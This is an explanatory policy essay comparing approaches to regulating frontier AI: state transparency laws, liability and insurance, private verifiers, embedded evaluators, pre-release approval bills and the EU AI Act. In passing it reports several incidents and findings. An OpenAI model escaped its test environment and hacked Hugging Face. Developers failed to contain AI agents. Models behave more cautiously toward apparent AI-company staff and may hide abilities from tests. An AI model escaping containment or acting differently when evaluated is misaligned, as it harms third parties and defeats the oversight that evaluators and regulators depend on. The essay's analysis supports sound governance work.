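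Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025. Winshell (2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that it had lost safety and liability provisions before it was signed. The attorney general also lost the power to update definitions, which matters especially for radical optionality because Winter and Bullock want agencies to be able to do so without a new statute.

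### The three state laws

New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The bill the legislature passed in June would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, but the signed version closely follows SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The three laws have nearly identical definitions and methods of enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The deadlines and fines below come mainly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and the whistleblower provisions for New York and Illinois from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws use the term "critical safety incident" for an event that a developer must report.

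| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Nearly the same definitions | Nearly the same definitions |
| What they must publish | A safety framework (large developers) and a transparency report for each new frontier model | A safety framework and transparency reports | Much the same |
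| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Report to the state |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year for large developers, from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on catastrophic risk | No provisions | Protection, an anonymous internal channel and a state hotline |
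| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Similar enforcement |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

New York also requires developers to register, and it lets its regulators write detailed rules, so it can adapt its law more easily than California can. The two laws are similar enough that the usual complaint about a patchwork of state rules mostly does not apply to them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that RAISE, the New York law, harmonises directly with California's.

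In June 2026 OpenAI proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the provisions of the three state laws into federal law, preempt the states and strengthen CAISI (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). This would meet Winter and Bullock's condition that a federal rule should accompany preemption, but it would also make it harder for a fourth state to adopt stricter rules.

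### Which developers to cover

All three laws use a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. Before any of them became law, Ball and his co-author, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, argued that this is the wrong thing to measure. The figure of 10²⁶ was a rough way to describe the generation of models after GPT-4, and did not come from research showing that models become dangerous at that point.

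SB 1047's threshold, which was based on the computing power used in training, soon became a less reliable guide to what a model could do. Shortly after Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a question before it answers. Such a model does better with more time to think, which uses computing power after training that the threshold doesn't cover. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. A developer can also run hundreds of small models in parallel, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a system is safer than one large model.

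Over time, a fixed threshold also has the opposite problem, because it begins to cover models far behind the frontier. Suppose training with 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. In ten years the same training would cost about $3 million, and a medium-sized software company could cross the threshold. Legislators added the $100 million minimum to SB 1047 to prevent this, but a fixed dollar amount can also become outdated. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its day, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its underlying model.

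Even counting the operations is difficult. Developers use one model to produce training data for another, and it is unclear whether the computing power for that data should count. Training runs fail and restart. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all its use might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer such questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold. A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, but then developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities.

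Some dangers have little to do with any particular model. A developer might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a training method, or fail to notice a saboteur among its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore prefer entity-based regulation. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Budgets change more slowly than models, and an official without technical training can understand them.

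They compare frontier developers with banks. A regulator can approve a drug once because the drug stays the same after approval, whereas a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A covered developer would report on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in all its systems, both at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to increase them. Under this arrangement, nobody would have to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one.

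A company might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few frontier developers. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous capabilities spreading to cheap models from small developers, beyond investing heavily in defences. A spending trigger is therefore best suited to risks that appear first at the frontier, and it could miss a small company's open-weight model that helps people make pathogens.

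The state laws are a compromise between the two approaches, since they combine a compute threshold with a revenue test. Revenue is an imperfect substitute for spending, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a frontier model and still face only California's lighter duties. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to Congress would close that gap by covering developers that meet either a revenue test or a spending test.

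### A published framework can still be a bad one

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it handles catastrophic risk but sets no standard that the explanation must meet. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could in effect say it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its policy. Without independent verification, the state might discover only the most flagrant violations.

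Supporters of disclosure reply that nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. Disclosure is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

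SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published and bars it from making materially false statements about doing so. The attorney general can therefore enforce promises that were once voluntary, at least until the company changes them. The public can compare one company's promises with another's.

This answers part of the objection, but it gives companies a reason to promise less, so that they have less to violate. The fines are unlikely to correct this. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Reputation may matter more to them, but that depends on whether outsiders can tell if a framework is careful or just well written.

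Audits could help with this, and Winter and Bullock regard them as the next step once good reporting rules exist. But an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its framework will approve a company whose framework promises little, as long as it keeps those promises. To judge whether the framework itself is adequate, the auditor needs a standard for adequacy, which supporters of disclosure say it is too early to set. Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in 2028, will begin to test how much auditors can do without such a standard.

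Much also depends on decisions that SB 53 leaves open. Singer and colleagues list several that California now has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They call the law a critical first step and want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. In that case, the riskiest use of a model might happen inside the company that built it, months before a public release required the company to publish a transparency report.

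## The case for liability, insurance and private auditing

The third camp wants courts, insurers and private auditors to push developers to adopt safer practices, so that government does not need an agency to license models. American tort law lets people claim damages from whoever wrongfully injured them. It almost certainly covers frontier developers for at least some harms already, as Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Victims can sue even if a model does harm inside the company that built it, before any public release.

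### How liability is meant to work

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a financial reason to prevent it. A developer pays under strict liability however careful it was, but under negligence, the standard in SB 1047, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In textbook theory, either rule leads a well-informed company to add precautions until another dollar of safety spending would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Officials don't have to work out which precautions are worth taking, and judges rule on harms that have happened instead of trying to predict them.

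The theory assumes that the company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and each year its models have a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident and a separate 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the accident to society is $100 million a year, and the developer expects to pay all of it. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million a year. Liability therefore gives the developer the full incentive to prevent the accident but only a twentieth of the incentive to prevent the catastrophe.

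Even the $500 million figure is right only if victims always win. After an engineered epidemic, they would have to show that the attack depended on the model's help, and investigators might never find the attacker, let alone the attacker's conversations with a chatbot. If the victims had an even chance of winning, the developer would count only $250 million. In the worst cases there might be no working court or nobody left to sue.

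Liability could still help if careless companies have small accidents before large ones. A court might add punitive damages to a minor case because of the catastrophe that nearly happened. If there were 100 such near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, $10 billion in extra damages each time would make up for the missing incentive, and a developer with $50 billion in assets could pay that. If there were only ten, the extra damages would have to be $100 billion each time, twice the developer's assets.

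### Ball's objection to suits over misuse

Ball would keep liability for a developer's own conduct. In 2025 he gave the hypothetical example of an OpenAI model that escapes its test environment and starts defrauding strangers. He thought OpenAI should probably have to pay in that case. The following year, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

Ball objects to lawsuits over what customers do with a model. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and Ball considers AI a similar platform on which other products and services will be built. Negligence also depends on which harms a company could reasonably have foreseen. Because people use intelligence for everything they do, Ball doubts that a court could say which misuses of it were unforeseeable.

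He also has practical complaints. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries, which avoids ordinary lawsuits. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame.

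The comparison with phone companies is weaker than the practical complaints. A phone company carries words that other people choose, whereas a model can write the attack code itself, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that only developers can provide. He also notes that many protected platforms are among the most heavily regulated businesses in America. His plan offers AI developers a lighter version of the same exchange of regulation for protection.

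### Ball's plan, step by step

1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private bodies to write safety and security standards. Each body must show technical competence and independence from the industry.
2. A developer may opt in to one of these bodies, which certifies that it meets the standards and audits it every year.
3. A certified developer gets a safe harbour, meaning that nobody can sue it in tort over other people's misuse of its models.
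4. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and decides whether to renew their licences.
5. The safe harbour does not protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its rules.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a body that was itself negligent, for instance by ignoring violations.

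These bodies are a type of independent verification organisation. Ball wants several, so that they compete on cost and method and some can specialise, for example in open-weight models. The commission would have no broad rule-making power, which he hopes will keep interest groups from using it for other purposes.

Competition gives developers a reason to choose the most lenient body, and the seventh step is meant to stop them. When a body loses its licence, every developer it certified loses the safe harbour. If a lax body overlooked a fault at one company and a disaster followed, its other clients would lose their protection too, so every developer has a reason to avoid lax bodies. But this threat could be too severe to carry out. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and if one body certified most of them, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at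 once. Developers would know that a commission might well hesitate to do that.

The offer also appeals least to the companies that liability already fails to deter. A start-up with few assets has little to lose in court, so it gains little from protection from liability and may not opt in.

Ball suggests a variant in which the full safe harbour covers only smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that threshold, either courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims showed otherwise, or the developer would have no protection. For catastrophic risk, this looks better than a full safe harbour for all incidents, which would remove the small incentive that liability provides. But developers would still consider only the losses they could afford to pay, so most of the benefit would have to come from the audits.

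### Objections to private verifiers

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, took the plan seriously partly because it might be politically possible. His *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal* reached no conclusion, and he was not sure he endorsed all of his own comments.

Anton Leicht, co-author of *The Next Mythos Moments*, also likes the general approach but makes three objections in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's "Private AI Governance"*. The first is that a developer that believes it is about to release a world-transforming technology might not worry about later lawsuits, so it would have little reason to opt in. Leicht considers these cases rare but thinks that many of the worst outcomes are concentrated in them. Government would therefore need to be able to step in before release, and officials might let that ability decay if private bodies did the everyday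 work.

Ball has a partial answer, because his list of frontier safeguards includes giving models to government for national security tests before deployment. His plan leaves room for a well-funded testing office like the one Winter and Bullock want but doesn't create one, and legislators who thought private bodies had solved the problem might see less need to fund it.

Leicht's second objection is that governments may treat advanced models as military secrets. Officials could exempt favoured developers from private oversight, or impose security requirements so expensive that few verifiers could enter the market. Events have given this objection some support, since by mid-2026 Ball himself was complaining about classified federal testing.

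Finally, Leicht argues that the plan depends on keeping a bad liability system, because developers opt in to escape it. Ball had said, in reply to a comment, that he "rejects the casino" of unpredictable lawsuits. Leicht answers that Ball's plan preserves that system and exposes newcomers and future technologies to it, when legislators might otherwise have reformed it. Ball regards the choice between courts and certification as a useful market test, but it would be a fairer test if the courts were a tolerable alternative.

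Stout, who compared verifiers' dependence on client fees to that of credit-rating agencies, also thinks they would examine the wrong thing. They would certify whole systems and recertify them after changes, which amounts to continuous supervision of a model's behaviour. Stout considers this indirect and often inefficient if the danger is misuse of particular capabilities. He also doubts that the legal categories are precise enough to audit against.

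Whole-system checks make more sense for loss of control, where the danger comes from how a model behaves rather than who has access to it. The problem of fees is harder to solve. Ball suggests making verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry, and having the commission look for conflicts of interest in its own audits. None of these measures changes who pays. A levy on all developers, shared out by the commission, would deal with that more directly, but it would also weaken the competition Ball hopes for.

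### When insurers can act as regulators

An insurer pays when its customer causes harm, so it has a reason to make the customer careful. It can charge risky companies more, inspect them, make them bear part of each loss, and refuse cover to those that do not follow safety rules. Some insurers fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

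Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses a two-step method to try to work out when insurers make companies more careful. The first step is to look for reasons companies take too little care without insurance, such as having too few assets to pay for the damage, expecting a government bailout, racing competitors or being overconfident. The more of these there are, the more an insurer could reduce the risk. The second step is to ask whether insurers are likely to try to reduce it, which depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market is organised. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

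On this analysis, insurers can add the most where accidents are catastrophic and the victims are not customers. The market puts little pressure on a company to prevent such accidents, and executives find it easy to ignore a disaster that has never happened.

Frontier AI fits this description well. Safety research has high initial costs, and rivals share the benefits. Each developer fears losing the market to rivals for good, and one serious accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Trout nevertheless concludes that insurers are unlikely to have much effect unless government intervenes.

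Trout favours a narrow mandate requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude, preferably through a single specialised insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Its members would share the cost of one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to care how the others behave. The law would forbid pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer using one would in effect be insuring itself.

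If a mandate required the developer with $50 billion in assets to carry $200 billion of cover for the catastrophe, an insurer would charge at least $2 billion a year, assuming a 1% annual chance of a full payout. A precaution that halved the risk would save the developer about $1 billion a year in premiums. Without insurance, the same precaution would be worth $250 million a year to the developer. The mandate would therefore make the incentive four times as strong, but it would still be much too small, because society would gain $5 billion a year from the precaution.

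This works only if the insurer can tell that the precaution halves the risk. There is no record of AI catastrophes to base a premium on. If the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, it will charge them all the same, and insured developers will have less reason to be careful. Insurers can also run out of money, so a mandate raises the limit on the losses companies take into account but does not remove it. Trout reviews evidence from critics of the idea, who have found insurers underpricing cover to win customers and encouraging box-ticking or even concealment of information. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, but it would also have less pressure to be efficient.

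Trout's plan is hard to combine with Ball's. Trout wants liability to be clear and suggests assigning it to the developer, possibly without proof of fault. Ball's full safe harbour would remove liability for misuse, leaving insurers with much less to cover. The two plans could work together under Ball's variant, which limits the safe harbour to smaller incidents. Certification would then apply to ordinary misuse, and insurance would be compulsory above the $500 million line.

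### The White House accord

The United States has so far adopted auditing without liability or insurance. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), its main commitments are that each company would set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

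The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing technical controls by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day. The pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

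A company that misses a deadline therefore faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. Unlike Ball's plan, the accord has no commission to license auditors and no safe harbour for a company to lose. Each company can choose its own auditor and write its own internal standards. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers. The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies keep to the schedule, they will have auditors about three months after signing, whereas Illinois's compulsory audits do not begin until 2028.

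### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have gone further than the accord. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outsiders have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, usually by examining one capability at a time. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a broader pilot on the dangers of AI agents that developers use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Such testing could detect dangers that arise before a model is released.

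In September Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside companies permanently, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, announced that six METR staff had received such access and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

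The right to redact worries professional auditors. Under the terms Amodei first set out, Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thought that reserving any such right meant "you've already lost the game". The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question", as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

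Some redaction is hard to avoid, since a full report on a model's ability to design pathogens might help someone design one. One safeguard is for the evaluator to read the redacted material and tell the public whether it matters. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where its pilot report noted otherwise. For a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read a version with five passages missing from the public version, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This is much better than unexplained redaction, but readers have to trust the evaluator.

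Working inside the company may make that trust harder to earn. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk start going to staff drinks and making friends, and then find it hard to criticise. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and they can hardly get it without spending time with staff. Bank supervisors face the same problem, and regularly rotating examiners would probably help.

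Models may also mislead evaluators. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI companies more cautiously, so an evaluator who looks like an employee could see better behaviour than a customer would. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this.

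Evaluators also have no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit must include, so two competent evaluators could examine the same model and disagree about whether it is safe to release. Either could publish a warning but would have no power to stop the release.

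## The case for approval before release

The fourth camp would give a public authority the power to stop a release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls that OpenAI advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023. Washington later turned against AI regulation, and support gathered around published safety frameworks instead. In 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal nonetheless proposed mandatory testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would have made developers submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market.

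The politics changed after the Mythos announcement in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. By December, members of Congress had published three proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei made the main case for approval before release in his June 2026 essay. In 2025 he had preferred transparency because the dangers were still unclear and because he had seen rigid rules go wrong inside Anthropic. His experience with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules for its own models, led him to conclude that a fixed list of requirements is very likely to go wrong. Staff can end up spending 95% of their compliance effort on items that matter very little, while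 some of the biggest risks are not on the list at all. A statute is also much harder to rewrite than a company policy. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for the same reason.

Amodei changed his mind about timing because of the AI model Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei writes that biological risks may soon follow and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind".

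His evidence was strongest for hacking. For the other dangers he relied on a forecast, as he had in 2024, but by 2026 one of his forecasts had come true. His case on loss of control has since grown stronger, because several developers announced over the summer that they had failed to contain AI agents.

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A frontier model would go through technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse its release if it failed.

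The comparison with drugs is awkward for him because later in the same essay he argues for faster drug approval. He complains that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, partly because regulators assume most candidates will fail. He explains the difference by saying that AI itself brings new dangers that appear very quickly, whereas in medicine he worries more about regulators delaying the benefits. Still, an AI regulator could develop the same habits as a drug regulator. His main protection against this is to keep the AI regulator's power narrow.

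### What Anthropic proposed

The framework that Anthropic published with Amodei's essay applies only to the largest developers. Together, the two documents contain these elements:

- Testing. A qualified third party would test each covered model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects.
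- Publication. Developers would publish a safety framework, test results and regular reports on their overall level of risk. At least one independent evaluator would publish a review of those reports.
- Blocking. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks in one of the four areas. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.
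- Security. Developers would protect their models and training systems against thieves, including their own staff.
- Incidents. Developers would promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.
- State laws. Congress would override state laws only if the federal law were at least as strong as this framework, and only on the subjects it covers. States could still regulate child safety, for example.

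The government could not use the blocking power against a model that gave bad tax advice or put illustrators out of work, so the power is narrow in scope, though strong. The proposal also includes several measures that the first camp favours, such as DNA screening, stockpiles of protective equipment and help for operators of critical infrastructure.

The narrow list omits a danger that Amodei discusses in another part of the essay, that a government or company could use AI to seize power, so officials could not block a model on that ground. The omission is reasonable, because a government that wanted to seize power would be the wrong body to decide which models might help it. But any list of four dangers is a guess about what will matter, and Amodei's own complaint about fixed lists applies to this one.

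Anthropic's proposal also differs from a licensing requirement, under which a company must wait for permission to release a model. Under Anthropic's framework, a company that had met the testing rules could release its model unless the government intervened.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated AI research, the fourth danger in the June proposal, is not on that list. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill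 represented the proposals the company had advocated since June.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The draft's use of the word "imminent" supports part of this criticism. Suppose a model created a 1% chance that terrorists would cause an epidemic within a year and kill a million people. That is 10,000 deaths on average, which almost anyone would call an unacceptable risk. But a court might decide that the attack is not imminent because it has only a 1% chance of happening.

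### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that, seven weeks later, the two representatives introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill.

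In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a different bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it combined a legal duty of care for AI companies with a power to block models, and would override state laws. In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), consumer groups and AI safety organisations asked for binding standards written by the government, and for Congress to let states go further. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

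Two new proposals came out in the first week of December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, as Hashim and colleagues point out. The table draws on their comparison and, for FRONTIER, also on the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), which describes the July version. Trahan has since revised the bill.

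| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat); Obernolte (Republican) co-led the July version | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who assesses developers or models | Licensed independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
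| What a developer needs before release | A published transparency report; there are no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government tests, and compliance with government safety standards |
| How officials can stop a model | An emergency order, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | By refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary can block release or issue an emergency order |
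| Models used only inside the company | Emergency orders apply to them | The approval rule concerns release | Government tests come before internal use too |

Only MONITOR is a licensing law in the strict sense. FRONTIER relies on private verifiers to report catastrophic risks. In the July version, only "very large" developers must hire a verifier, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

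FRONTIER also uses the word "imminent", but defines it more broadly than usual. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". A model that made an attack noticeably more likely might therefore qualify even if nobody was yet planning one, though a developer's lawyers would certainly dispute that reading.

Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of the three. It would set standards and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is narrower than liability for everything a customer does, and it roughly covers the kind of case in which Ball also thought a developer should pay. The draft would also let CAISI, the federal testing body, limit how fast capabilities grow. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI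 Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office.

SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later, in September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that another year or two of progress at the current rate would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The safety standards could therefore take effect after the release of the systems for which they are most needed.

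### Pre-release review without a statute

The United States already reviews some models before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, sets up a framework for developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for federal review.

The arrangement is less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. On June 12 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to ask what legal authority and technical tests the department had relied on, and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). After that, any developer deciding whether to cooperate with a review knew that officials had other ways to restrict its model.

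In August five Democratic senators complained that nobody could predict how the government would treat a new model. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, calls the administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI haphazard. In their letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the senators asked the administration to work with Congress to set a public framework in law, so that companies and their customers could understand the rules. Schiff signed the letter and later introduced MONITOR.

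### What the European Union can do

The EU AI Act gives regulators power over frontier models without requiring approval before release. The Act has rules for particular uses, such as hiring, and a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Most providers of these models must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, have heavier duties. They must also test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

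These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them for another year. Although the EU has postponed other parts of the Act, the enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 let the Commission:

1. demand documents and information from a provider;
2. evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code;
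3. require the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found;
4. restrict a model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it;
5. fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Under FRONTIER's July version, a company that violated an emergency order would owe at most $10 million a day for each violation, so a single violation would have to last at least 150 days to incur the same fine.

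A provider can release a model in Europe without the Commission's permission. This avoids a queue for approval, and the Commission can learn from how people use the model. But a recall is of little use against an open-weight model. For a model that runs on its developer's servers, reversing a release is much closer to blocking it, provided officials act before anyone does serious harm.

### Unreliable tests

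Pre-release review depends on tests that can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Aircraft engineers can learn from a century of accidents, but AI evaluators have no comparable record. Unlike aircraft, AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested, as Transluce found.

Even a good test would make many mistakes if few models were dangerous. Suppose officials review 20 models a year, of which one is unacceptably dangerous, and their test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Over ten years, it would stop nine of the ten dangerous models but also hold back 19 of the 190 safe ones. About two-thirds of the refusals would be errors.

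Leaving aside the cost of running them, the tests would still be worth having if the nine dangerous models they caught would each have done, on average, more than about twice as much harm as one mistaken delay. A catastrophe easily meets that condition. The result is worse if models can hide their abilities. If the test caught only two of the ten dangerous models, the other eight would go on sale with the government's approval, which might lead customers to take fewer precautions.

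Supporters reply that checks can continue after approval. Later checks matter because approval can fail, as it did when the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating part of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes killed 346 people before the agency grounded the aircraft in March 2019. FRONTIER would give verifiers access to a developer's records at any time, and Amodei wants a power to reverse releases. These measures help most when a model's faults first appear in small incidents.

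### Missed deadlines

A new agency may also be too slow. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a federal blueprint for AI oversight, warns that a requirement for testing before release will be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

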